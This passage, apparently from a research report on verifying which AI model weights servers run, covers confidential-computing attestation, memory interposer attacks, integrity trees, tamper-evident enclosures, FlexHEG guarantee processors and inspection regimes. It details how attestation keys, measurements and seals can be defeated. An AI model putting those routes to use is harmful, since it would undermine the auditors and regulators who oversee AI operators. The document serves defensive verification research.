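3. The inspector disconnects the server from the network and obtains a quote from it directly. Otherwise, the operator could forward the request and present another machine's PIID.
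4. The inspector compares the processors in Intel's manifest with the operator's inventory, and the auditor signs an endorsement that names the operator as owner.
5. Users' software accepts attestation only from machines with a current endorsement from the auditor.

The auditor wants to record an inspection date, a seal number and a statement that the inspector found no tampering. Version 1.0 of the existing format has room for the owner's name but not for these. Bronk and colleagues require signers who need additional meanings to publish their own profile, so auditors would have to agree on one.

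The larger problem is that the operator could tamper with the hardware after the inspector leaves, making the statement out of date. An interposer attack can take only minutes, so even an endorsement that expired after a day would leave enough time for one. A short expiry period limits how long the operator can benefit from secrets stolen this way, but the auditor still needs seals or monitoring that would reveal the attack.

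Short expiry dates also take a lot of inspectors' time if each renewal requires a visit. At half an hour per server, inspecting 10,000 servers would take 5,000 hours, so visiting every server once a month would require about 30 full-time inspectors. The auditor could inspect a random sample and renew the other endorsements without a visit, but those renewals would then depend on the result of the sample.

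Operators may object that the endorsements reveal too much. Bronk and colleagues warn that anyone who receives one learns who owns the machine, and that a complete set would reveal the size of an AI company's fleet. The DCEA paper proposes using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the details behind it, to show users that a machine belongs to an approved cloud without naming the cloud. An AI operator might similarly prove that a server is on the auditor's list without revealing its identifier. But the auditor would still need a way to count how much each machine produces, or a single stolen key could again be used to impersonate the whole fleet.

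Users and foreign governments would also have to decide whether they trust the auditor. A national regulator may want its country's leading AI company to succeed, so other governments would have good reason to doubt its signature. They could ask for a second auditor's signature as well. The format allows two auditors to sign separate endorsements for the same machine, and users' software could require both. That would protect against one biased auditor, provided that each had inspected the server with its own people and equipment.

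## What would have to change inside the chip and its memory?

An auditor's endorsement of a server goes out of date quickly, because the operator can attach an interposer minutes after the auditor leaves. This would matter much less if the processor could protect its secrets and detect stale data even with an interposer in place. Early SGX did both, but only for a small area of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM researchers think a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

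### Encryption that changes with every write

WireTap and TEE.fail worked because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Early SGX avoided this by giving every 64-byte cache line a version number that went up at each write. Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy (2024), in *Toleo*, write the encryption as

c = AES_CTR(k, v, p)

where k is the secret key, v the version and p the plaintext. Because the version never repeats, writing the same value twice gives two different ciphertexts, and an attacker can no longer build a dictionary.

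The processor needs the version number again to decrypt the line. A terabyte contains about 17 billion cache lines, so most of the version numbers have to be stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker can reach them. If the attacker restores an old version number, the processor may reuse it, and the attacker can then compare the two ciphertexts to see where the plaintexts differ. So this kind of encryption is safe only if the version numbers are fresh.

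### How a tree detects stale data

The processor also uses the version to compute each line's MAC. If an attacker restores an old line and its old MAC, the check fails because the version has since changed. But if the attacker restores the old version too, all three match and the check passes. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes the same problem in AI chips and the usual solution, a tree of checks with its root stored on the chip.

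In an early SGX tree, each node holds eight version numbers and a tag. The processor computes the tag using a counter stored one level up. Suppose a cache line holds a flag that records whether the inference server may load another weight file. The line is at version 41, its node's counter is 87, and the on-chip counter above that is 203.

1. The server clears the flag. The processor encrypts the line with version 42, raises the two counters to 88 and 204, and recomputes the tags.
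2. The attacker restores the old line, its old MAC and the old node with version 41.
3. When the server next reads the flag, the processor checks the node's tag using counter 88. The old tag came from counter 87, so the check fails.
4. If the attacker also restores the old 87, the processor checks the node that contains it using the on-chip counter. This is now 204, and the old tag came from 203.

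The attacker can't reach the on-chip counter, so they can't restore a complete set of old values. DDRop would fail too, because dropping a write leaves old data in memory but the counter has already gone up.

### What a tree costs for one terabyte

With eight entries per node, a tree for one terabyte needs 12 levels, because 8¹² is the first power of eight larger than the number of cache lines. Dong and colleagues get 7 levels for 128 megabytes and 13 for 28 terabytes by the same reasoning. Storing about 3 kilobytes of counters on the chip would leave 9 levels in external memory.

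The storage follows from the sizes early SGX used, which were 56 bits for each version and each tag, packed into 64-byte nodes.

| Extra data for 1 TB of protected memory | Size |
|---|---|
| MACs for the data | 128 GB |
| Level 1, the version numbers | 128 GB |
| Level 2 | 16 GB |
| Level 3 | 2 GB |
| Levels 4 to 9 | 0.3 GB |
| Total | About 274 GB |

An operator would therefore have to buy about 27 percent more memory. The delay is probably a bigger obstacle, since one read could require nine more to check the versions and another for the MAC. Processors can avoid many of these extra reads by caching recently used versions, but Dong and colleagues cite hit rates of only 60 to 70 percent.

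Researchers have made the tree smaller by using the fact that neighbouring lines often have similar version numbers. One design, Morphable Counters, fits the version numbers of 128 lines into one node. If every level were packed that tightly, a terabyte would need five levels, and the version numbers would take 8 gigabytes instead of 128. According to Dong and colleagues, such designs have supported up to 64 gigabytes of protected memory.

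Version numbers for AI weights should be especially easy to compress in this way, because the server writes the weights once and then only reads them. One version number could cover a whole weight file. Some designs for AI accelerators already assign one version number to each block of model data, or compute it from the program's known order of operations instead of storing it.

### Replacing the tree with a trusted memory device

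Toleo, the design by Dong and colleagues, replaces the tree with a separate memory device that stores the version numbers. The device's memory and control logic share a sealed package, and an encrypted link with its own replay protection connects it to the processor. One 168-gigabyte device could serve four servers with a total of 28 terabytes of memory.

Dong and colleagues simulated 12 programs on a machine modelled on a quarter of an AMD server processor. Encryption with MACs slowed the programs by 18 percent on average. Adding freshness slowed most of them by only another 1 to 2 percent, but the worst affected, a database program called memcached, slowed by a further 11 percent. Most of the overhead came from fetching MACs. The overhead was above average for programs that use memory heavily, including a small language model running on the CPU. On an AI server, the GPUs do most of the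 work of running the model in their own memory, so serving would probably slow down less.

To save space, the device stores only the last 27 bits of each version and keeps them secret. An attacker who replays an old line has about a 1 in 134 million chance of matching the version, and a failed attempt shuts the machine down. An owner can restart it and try again, but if each restart took ten minutes, 10,000 servers doing nothing else would take about three months on average to succeed once.

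Toleo exists only as a simulation, but AMD advertises replay protection in a different kind of product, the Versal Premium Gen 2, a chip with reprogrammable logic for industrial and data centre equipment. ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says the chip's memory encryption can use "rolling counters" to block replay attacks, but gives no figures for the overhead. This at least shows that a large chip maker thinks the feature is worth selling to customers who worry about someone tapping the memory.

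A smaller change might be to protect only the memory that attestation depends on, such as the launch measurement and the tables that map a virtual machine's memory. DDRop forges measurements through those tables, so a small tree covering this memory might be enough to stop it. But an operator could still replay data inside the inference server, including the flag in the example above.

### Intel's cryptographic integrity mode

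Intel already sells a partial fix, the cryptographic integrity mode that adds a short MAC to each cache line. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, but Intel's announcement doesn't include a figure for the slowdown. The 18 percent from the Toleo simulation is a poor estimate, because Intel's processors don't have to fetch the MACs separately.

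DDRop shows where the mode helps. When the host gives a confidential virtual machine a new page for its memory tables, Intel's trusted firmware first fills the page with empty entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues drop those writes, which leaves in place old ciphertext that they have prepared to decrypt to table entries of their choice. Their virtual machine can then read and write any address in the server's memory.

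TDX encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a different key. If the attacker's machine writes into another machine's memory, it uses the wrong key, and the result decrypts to random noise. This is why the debug attack worked only half the time. Cryptographic integrity mode would prevent the attack altogether, because the message authentication code (MAC) wouldn't match.

TDX encrypts the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine with that machine's own key. The attacker can therefore overwrite the measurement and get a valid MAC, so the mode doesn't detect the change.

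The mode therefore protects the approved server from DDRop but doesn't stop a different server from posing as it. The mode also still uses the deterministic encryption that TEE.fail exploited. An auditor should probably still require the mode where it is available, because it protects against one attack without new hardware.

### Memory inside the package

AI GPUs already have their high-bandwidth memory inside the processor's sealed package, where an interposer can't reach it. The connections inside such a package are less than 30 micrometres across, which Dong and colleagues put at 50 to 300 times smaller than those between a CPU and its memory. They argue that opening the package to attach wires would destroy the chip, but they assumed this and did not test it. If they are right, the memory needs no tree, because nobody can put old data back into it.

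Most of a large model is already in memory of this kind. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of an NVIDIA B200 as 183 gigabytes, so a server with eight B200s has nearly 1.5 terabytes. But the CPU still uses ordinary memory modules, and the TEE.fail researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, describe confidential virtual machines as the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. Sealing the GPU's memory therefore doesn't stop their attack.

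NVIDIA doesn't promise that the sealed memory will resist physical attacks. The encrypted link between the CPU and the GPUs may be another weak point. Asad and Grunseid found that on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, ordinary OpenSSL code on the CPU encrypts the data transfers. The keys are therefore presumably in the virtual machine's memory. An operator who used DDRop to switch on debug mode could probably read them there, though nobody has demonstrated this.

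Asad and Grunseid also write that the hardware detects replay of a virtual machine's memory. Intel doesn't claim this for TDX, and DDRop has since shown that the claim is false. Asad and Grunseid measured performance and took the security guarantees as given.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin platform pairs its GPUs with a CPU that NVIDIA designed. Using this CPU as the trust anchor instead of Intel's or AMD's would help an auditor only if its memory were out of the operator's reach or protected against replay. NVIDIA would then also be vouching for both the CPU and the GPUs.

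Moving all of a server's main memory into the package would be expensive. AMD will sell versions of the Versal Premium Gen 2 with memory in the package, but they hold at most 32 gigabytes, according to HotHardware's *New AMD Versal SoCs Deliver Big Bandwidth Wins Via On-Package LPDDR5X*. That could hold the keys, the memory tables and a small inference program, but not the terabyte of data that a server's memory usually holds.

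The GPU could also take over more of the attestation. If it hashed the weights in its own memory and signed the result, the auditor would depend less on the CPU. But the CPU controls which programs the GPU runs, so the GPU would also have to block any other weights afterwards. Users' encrypted connections would also have to end inside the GPU, or the CPU could send their prompts somewhere else. All this would require a substantial redesign.

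### Keeping the signing key inside the chip

TEE.fail obtained Intel's certifying key by watching an SGX program sign with it. The signature method, ECDSA, uses a new secret number u for each signature. If d is the private key and z is the hash of the message, the signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (z + r·d) / u

and all the arithmetic is done modulo a fixed large number. Rearranging gives

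d = (s·u − z) / r

Everything on the right except u is public, so anyone who learns u for a single signature can calculate the private key.

The signing program processes u a few bits at a time and uses each group to choose an entry from a table. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table's entries, so they could see on the memory bus which entry the program chose each time. They needed to observe only one signature to recover u.

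If the chip signed entirely in its own internal memory, the interposer could not observe the signing. AMD's separate security processor, the PSP, already works this way.

But researchers have obtained secrets from inside AMD's chips by other means. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that in 2021, a team at TU Berlin used voltage glitching to extract keys from the PSP in EPYC server processors. Voltage glitching means briefly disturbing the power supply so that the processor makes a mistake that helps the attacker, such as skipping a security check. In 2025, researchers reported extending the technique to a Zen 4 desktop chip, and AMD replied that such attacks were outside its threat model.

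Keeping the key inside the chip also does nothing against DDRop, which doesn't need the key, and it doesn't protect the keys for users' connections, which stay in ordinary memory.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing the key. It relies on tiny differences between chips that can be measured electrically. For example, many memory cells settle at the same value, 0 or 1, almost every time the power comes on, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The chip reads this pattern, corrects the few cells that vary, and derives the key from it when needed. An attacker who opens a switched-off chip finds no stored key, and probing tends to disturb the variations that produce it.

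A PUF protects the key while it isn't in use. If the signing program worked in external memory, as Intel's does, an interposer could still extract the key. A chip maker would have to combine a PUF with signing inside the chip and some defence against glitching.

### Sensors against probing and glitching

Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, so the back of the silicon faces up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. According to TechRadar, an attacker who removes the lid and thins the silicon can watch the transistors switch, or use a laser to cause errors. The metal shields on the front of the chip don't cover this side.

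In November 2026, AMD announced three Versal TR chips with a defence against such attacks. A second piece of silicon, full of sensors, covers the entire back of the main one. If someone tampers with it or removes it, the chip won't start. AMD also says the two pieces are cryptographically bound, which presumably prevents an attacker from fitting a substitute, but it hasn't explained how this works. The chips also have an improved glitch detector and a new one for glitches that affect two power supplies at once.

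Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so independent laboratories can't test any of this until then. AMD says that "tamper-resistant" doesn't mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attacks. Cost has held back similar shields. The French research institute CEA-Leti presented one in 2017, and researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such defences were highly effective but expensive.

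Versal TR chips are not server processors, and the announcement doesn't change the threat model for EPYC. AMD also hasn't changed its position on its older programmable chips. In its September bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), AMD puts optical probing outside the threat model and suggests that customers at higher risk consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

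Even if EPYC and Xeon processors had them, these sensors wouldn't detect an interposer, which never touches the silicon. Sensors would become more important once chip makers had fixed the memory, because a determined operator would then have to attack the chip itself. The sensors would also have to destroy the key, not merely stop the chip from starting, because an operator with thousands of servers can sacrifice a few processors to extract the key from one.

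### Open hardware

All these changes leave the auditor trusting the manufacturer to have built what it describes. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to remove that trust with open designs that a community could have manufactured. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes three projects:

- The Belgian university UCLouvain and the SIMPLE-Crypto group are working on a signing chip with a PUF. This is a four-year programme.
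- Another project combines open chip designs with IRIS, a way of inspecting a finished chip without destroying it.
- The company Fabric Cryptography is leading work on a complete new TEE, which still needs a feasibility study before anyone builds it.

The post's author expects the whole effort to take years and cost millions of dollars. The author also toned down a claim about PUFs after a reader objected to "physically impossible" and suggested that such a chip is meant to make extraction infeasible under stated assumptions.

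Open hardware would help most when the operator designs its own AI chips, as Google does, because no outside manufacturer vouches for them. An auditor could compare the chip with a published design. But the inspection method IRIS takes infrared images through the back of the silicon, and a sensor layer like the one on Versal TR would presumably block the view. Chip makers may therefore have to choose between protecting a chip from attackers and allowing this kind of inspection.

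An open chip design can still be insecure. If it used deterministic memory encryption, an interposer would work against it as well as against a Xeon.

### What servers already in use can gain

Of these changes, only cryptographic integrity mode is available on Intel servers that operators already own, and only on some of them. The table compares how well the changes protect against the two kinds of interposer attack.

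| Change | Stops an attacker reading keys from the bus | Stops stale or redirected memory | Possible without new silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption that varies with each write | Yes, if the versions are fresh | No | No |
| The same, with a tree or a trusted version store | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptographic integrity mode | No | Partly | On some Xeon processors |
| All CPU memory inside the package | Yes, if nobody can open it | Yes, if nobody can open it | No |
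| Signing inside the chip | Only for the attestation key | No | AMD already does it |
| PUF | No | No | No |
| Sensors on the chip | No | No | No |

None of these changes would be likely to stop Fabricked or Mior, which AMD has to patch separately.

Only the tree, the trusted version store and in-package memory deal with both kinds of attack, and all three need a new processor. An operator that bought thousands of servers this year is unlikely to replace them all to satisfy an auditor. Chuang and colleagues say that scalable encryption without the present weaknesses still needs research, and they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

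An operator may not have to replace everything, because the weakness is in the CPU and its memory, while the GPUs account for most of the price of an AI server. In servers where the GPUs sit on a separate board, the operator could in principle replace the CPU's board and keep the rest. Once a suitable processor exists, an auditor or regulator could require this replacement, which would cost far less than a new fleet.

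## Can a sealed enclosure protect an AI server from its owner?

Until a suitable processor exists, an auditor could ask the operator to put its current servers in boxes that the operator can't open secretly. The operator then couldn't fit an interposer without breaking a seal or setting off an alarm, though the weakness in the memory encryption would remain.

The enclosure would have to contain the CPU and its memory modules as well as the GPUs, because the CPU's quote links the rest of the evidence together. It wouldn't stop Fabricked or Mior, which the owner can carry out through the firmware without opening the enclosure.

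### Which claims an enclosure can support

A tamper-evident enclosure retains traces of interference that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect interference and make the device erase its keys or disable itself. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that evidence of tampering is enough to verify how an operator has used its machines. A promise about future use needs a tamper response that permanently disables the machine before the owner can bypass the controls.

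Suppose an auditor seals a server on 1 March and comes back on 1 June. If the seal is intact, the auditor can rely on the server's attestation reports from those three months, at least with regard to physical attacks. But a user who receives a report on 15 April has to wait until June to learn whether it was sound. If the seal is broken, the auditor has to discard all three months of reports, because the seal doesn't show when the owner opened the box.

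If the enclosure erases keys when it is opened, an owner who opens it will destroy the attestation key before they can read it. The server can't sign any more reports, so users' software will refuse to connect to it. The GPUs still work, though, and the owner can use them for something else.

| Claim | Tamper-evident seal | Enclosure that erases keys | Enclosure that disables the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
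| The server ran the attested software between two inspections | Yes, after the second inspection | Yes | Yes |
| A report signed today is true | Not until the next inspection | Yes | Yes |
| The GPUs will never run an unapproved model | No | No | Yes, if a control inside also blocks such models |

Erasing the keys, without destroying the machine, is enough for an auditor who wants to know which weights are answering users. A seal may be enough if the auditor can wait for the answer. Permanently disabling the machine is a defense against an overt adversary, such as a country that abandons a treaty and doesn't care who sees the broken seals.

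If a server erased its keys, the operator could claim that it had simply broken down. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each machine send a regular "all OK" signal, so that someone investigates whenever the signal stops.

Inspectors must also be able to see the traces of tampering. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for devices that store cryptographic keys, describes a small device whose electronics are encased in epoxy resin. The resin would show signs of an attack, but nobody can inspect it because it is inside a sealed outer case. Entrust therefore treats the resin as a barrier and relies on the outer seal for evidence of tampering.

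### How hardware security modules protect keys

Entrust's devices are hardware security modules, small computers that store and use keys without revealing them. Banks have relied on such modules for decades. The US standard for them, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of physical security. At level 2, tampering must leave traces. At level 3, the module must also erase its keys when someone opens a cover. At level 4, the enclosure must detect penetration from any direction, and the module must protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

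In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at the top level of the FIPS 140 scheme, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Such enclosures often use a thin conductor that winds back and forth across the walls. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts the conductor, the reading changes and the module erases its keys.

Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. Cooling is a threat because a chilled memory chip can hold its contents for a while after losing power, which gives an attacker time to read a key stored there. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the module. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system by cutting one alarm wire.

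Manufacturers publish little about how their best enclosures work, because secrecy is part of the defence. A bank that trusts IBM can accept this. Two governments checking each other's AI companies would find it harder to accept, since each would want to examine the design for weaknesses that the other might know about.

Some hardware security modules are the size of a server and need airflow. *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, from the specialist manufacturer Entrust, describes one with a seal and tamper switches on its lid and baffles behind its vents to block tools. The device's certificate, for level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard, covers only a smaller module inside the box, so the ventilated chassis as a whole has not yet been certified.

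### Deriving the key from the enclosure

An alarm that depends on a battery fails if the battery does. Engineers have therefore designed enclosures that work as PUFs, the physically unclonable functions described in the previous section. Here the key comes from the electrical properties of the wall, as follows:

1. The manufacturer wraps the device in a cover containing a fine conductive mesh. Small variations in production make every mesh slightly different.
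2. The device measures the mesh, derives a key from the result, and encrypts its secrets with that key. It doesn't store the key.
3. Each time the power comes on, the device measures the mesh again, corrects for small changes, and derives the same key.
4. If someone has drilled through the cover while the power was off, the measurements no longer match. The device derives the wrong key and can't decrypt anything.

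Engineers are developing such covers for other equipment that must work in hostile places. *PUF-Based Tamper Protection for Global Satellite Navigation* (2025) describes a recent example.

A PUF enclosure on an AI server would still need active sensors. Deriving the key can take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, but stopping some attacks requires a response within about a millisecond. A server may also run for months without a restart, so a check at power-on would happen too rarely. While the key is in use, it passes through wires and registers that an attacker might probe, unless the designer places them where reaching them would destroy the mesh.

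A PUF is also a poor way to permanently disable a GPU. Losing the key would stop the GPU only if the GPU needed something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. But an owner who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it to revive every GPU of the same model, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

### Heat, cables and repairs

A hardware security module can be a small card that gives off little heat and rarely needs repair. An NVIDIA B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the eight in an eight-GPU server can produce nearly 10 kilowatts.

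The server's heat has to get out through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider placing the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Otherwise, the enclosure has to surround the cooler too and let air or liquid through. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that gives no straight line of sight into the box, with radio signals to detect changes in its shape. For liquid, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop outside. The radio method is at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that researchers had tested only against metal probes, so a plastic or glass tool might go undetected.

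Cables also have to pass through the enclosure wall, and the owner can read or change any unprotected data on them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100 GPU's link to the rest of the server would take computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of the GPU's own. The fast links between GPUs would take about 3 percent, and the GPU's memory about 11 percent. It therefore makes sense to keep the memory inside the enclosure, and a larger enclosure can also hold the links between GPUs.

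Repairs may be the hardest problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 GPUs, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware issues caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. That is at most about 360 hardware faults, or one a year for every six or seven GPUs. At that rate, the fleet of 10,000 eight-GPU servers from the earlier example would have about 34 faults a day. Many might clear after a restart, but if only one in ten required a technician to open the box, inspectors would have to watch three or four repairs and reseal the servers every day.

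The operator could instead seal spare GPUs inside each enclosure and leave the failed ones in place. NVIDIA's NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs. If one hardware fault in ten permanently disabled a GPU, a rack would lose about one GPU a year. It would need four or five spares to last four years, or roughly 6 percent more GPUs. Spares work best in a rack like this, where every GPU connects to central switches. Google arranges its TPUs in a grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

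The size of the enclosure involves the same tradeoff. A box around a tray or rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, because it can follow standard dimensions and needn't fit each new GPU. But it contains more parts that can fail, and an owner who gets in once can reach all of them. Petrie and Aarne mention enclosing the whole data centre as the extreme case. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, proposes something close to this, with attestation across the site and tamper-evident security cameras.

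An auditor worried only about interposers might need only a much smaller box around the CPU and its memory modules, since the GPUs' memory is already sealed in. Far less heat would have to be removed from such a box, and technicians could replace GPUs without opening it. It would leave the GPUs open to physical attacks that nobody has yet published, but that risk is probably reasonable for a domestic regulator that wants protection within a year or two.

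The value of the hardware is a reason to avoid self-destruction. A bank whose security module erases its keys by mistake can restore them from a backup, but a destroyed GPU cannot be restored. If false alarms destroyed one server in 200 each year, the operator would lose 2 percent of its fleet over four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would accept a total cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical scenarios, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with support from the highest level. False alarms alone could use up the 1 to 2 percent budget, and the spare GPUs would slightly exceed the 5 percent budget.

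### The FlexHEG proposal

The most detailed design for enclosing AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline, included a processor that instructions must pass through before they reach the AI chip, and a clock protected by tamper detection. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne developed the idea in a three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

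*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in an enclosure with its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, both chips erase their secrets, including the key that signs claims about their work. The response could also include blowing many microscopic fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently.

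The guarantee processor observes what the AI chip does, checks it against agreed rules, and signs a certificate that the owner can show to others. It can be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, so its designers could publish the whole design for outsiders to inspect. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU, so that it could recompute a random sample of the results. If it checked one result in 192, it would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified 1,000 results.

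In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. To check for audited weights, this processor could hash each incoming weight file, compare the hash with the auditor's digest, and block the file if they differ. The evidence would no longer depend on an Intel or AMD processor with exposed memory. They don't work through this case, and their main example is counting the operations that went into a training run.

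There are two ways to add the hardware. In the integrated version, the chip maker builds the guarantee processor into the accelerator. This is more secure because signals that stay inside a chip are hard to alter, but it needs the manufacturer's help and can't protect chips already sold. In the retrofitted version, someone else makes the parts and adds them to existing machines. The best part to replace is the network interface controller, the card that connects each accelerator to the data centre's network.

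This card isn't ideally placed for checking weights because, on an NVL72, it carries traffic between racks, while saved weights arrive over a separate network. The guarantee processor could read the weights directly from the GPU's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might falsify what it reads. In April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also blocked such reads by other companies' devices, so an operator couldn't simply combine the retrofit with the attestation it already had.

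Their estimates of the work are as follows:

| Task | Estimated effort |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evident methods to AI accelerators | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Study existing network cards as guarantee processors | 2 to 4 person-years |
| Design an open guarantee processor | 10 to 40 person-years |
| Record what the accelerators compute and verify the record | About 24 person-years |
| Check the record against rules automatically | 14 person-years or more |

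The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. The enclosure is a small part of this because it only has to show tampering. They suggest that building an enclosure that could withstand a state acting openly could be a separate project, and that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether one can be built.

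They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest round of data centre construction. By their estimates, the integrated version can't meet that date. They expect it to take 1 to 4 years to add it to all the leading chips and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, both steps would have been finished between late 2028 and early 2033. The retrofitted version could take 2 to 4 years if it proves easy to integrate.

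An auditor could use a tamper-evident box sooner than the rest of FlexHEG, since Petrie and Aarne think one could be in use within 1 to 3 years. The box doesn't need the other parts, and an auditor could combine it with ordinary attestation after the same inspection and factory reset that would precede an auditor's endorsement.

### Money, prototypes and tests

FlexHEG received funding before the full report appeared. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants from a $4.1 million round, well below the budget Petrie and Aarne later proposed. The company Earendil was to receive $1.34 million for two projects, Amodo Design $1.23 million and TamperSec $461,000. Most of the rest was for universities. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers another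 $2 million to $10 million for work that includes secure enclosures, prototypes and attempts to break them.

Some of the resulting work measures chips from outside instead of enclosing them. Petrie and Aarne mention an early FlexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail. Amodo Design has since supplied the GPU for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which also relies on external measurements.

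TamperSec makes enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement, Jonathan H writes that the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. That is the company's own claim, so an auditor would want an independent laboratory to test it.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, describes eight tests of small explosive charges on an older NVIDIA GPU as a possible response to tampering. Some shattered the chip, but three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker argues that physical destruction protects better than erasing keys. It would also require permits, trained staff and a container that keeps people safe, and the speaker leaves the connection to advanced tamper sensors for future work. Data centre operators seem unlikely to accept thousands of explosive charges when erasing a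 key would satisfy most auditors.

More independent testing may follow. Lucid Computing plans to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100 GPUs each and let an outside team attack them (*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*). Lucid wouldn't review the test plan in advance, and the results would be published even if they were bad. Such tests are badly needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the open research problems and says that many verification technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

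### When someone gets through

Petrie and Aarne cite research showing that people could apparently defeat some Cold War seals. They also mention an older IBM security module from which researchers extracted a key by misusing its software commands, without opening the case. A module with a strong enclosure can therefore still leak secrets through the commands it accepts. No one has publicly broken the current top-level devices from IBM and Private Machines, but Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably get through the best enclosures available.

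They argue that an enclosure can be breakable as long as it makes the owner lose more than they gain by cheating. Opening many servers without detection is much harder than opening one. Suppose a crew reseals the servers it opens, and inspectors recognise only one forged seal in ten. If the crew opens 3,000 of 10,000 servers and inspectors examine 100 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of recognising at least one forgery.

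This calculation assumes that each forgery has an independent chance of leaving a trace. If the crew has found a method that leaves none, examining more seals won't help. The owner can look for such a method on spare enclosures, so the auditor should control who can buy them and count every one. Using several kinds of protection also helps, because the crew then has to defeat all of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards, access control and inspection instead of relying on seals or PUFs alone.

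Petrie and Aarne's historical examples are less reassuring than they intend. They expect a company to limit any cheating to a few trusted employees because others might talk. But they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests fraudulently for years. They also credit inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention with making secret violations more difficult. But the convention has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

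States may also help design the enclosure, and one could add a subtle weakness, such as a wall that lets a particular kind of laser through. Petrie and Aarne admit that this may be very hard to rule out.

Sampling also gives little protection against small-scale cheating. If the operator opens only one of its 10,000 servers, to serve an unapproved model to one important customer, the same 100 inspections have a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it. Protection then depends almost entirely on whether the enclosure can erase the keys before the owner reaches them.

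## What would inspectors and continuous monitoring have to do?

Until someone has built and tested an enclosure that erases a server's keys before the owner can steal them, people have to provide part of that protection. They need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where each server has been and who could have opened it. An owner can steal a key in about 15 minutes, so even a short gap in the record could be long enough for a theft.

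Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. In their low-tech approach, which they think governments could start immediately, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. The main goal is to ensure that declared chips don't leave. An auditor worried about interposers also has to know what people do to the servers inside the data centre.

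### Before the server is switched on

The most important thing the chip maker can give the auditor is a list identifying every processor it sells to the operator. The auditor can compare this list with the machines the operator declares and ask where any undeclared processors are. The operator could use an undeclared server to test attacks. The list would miss processors bought second-hand, but it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

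Someone could also alter the chips during manufacture. Baker and colleagues suggest overseeing production, or taking a random sample of finished chips, removing their layers one at a time, and checking the circuits against the design. They expect security work of this kind to be slow and expensive. An auditor could probably skip it at first for Intel and NVIDIA chips, but skipping it would be harder to justify if the operator designs its own chips.

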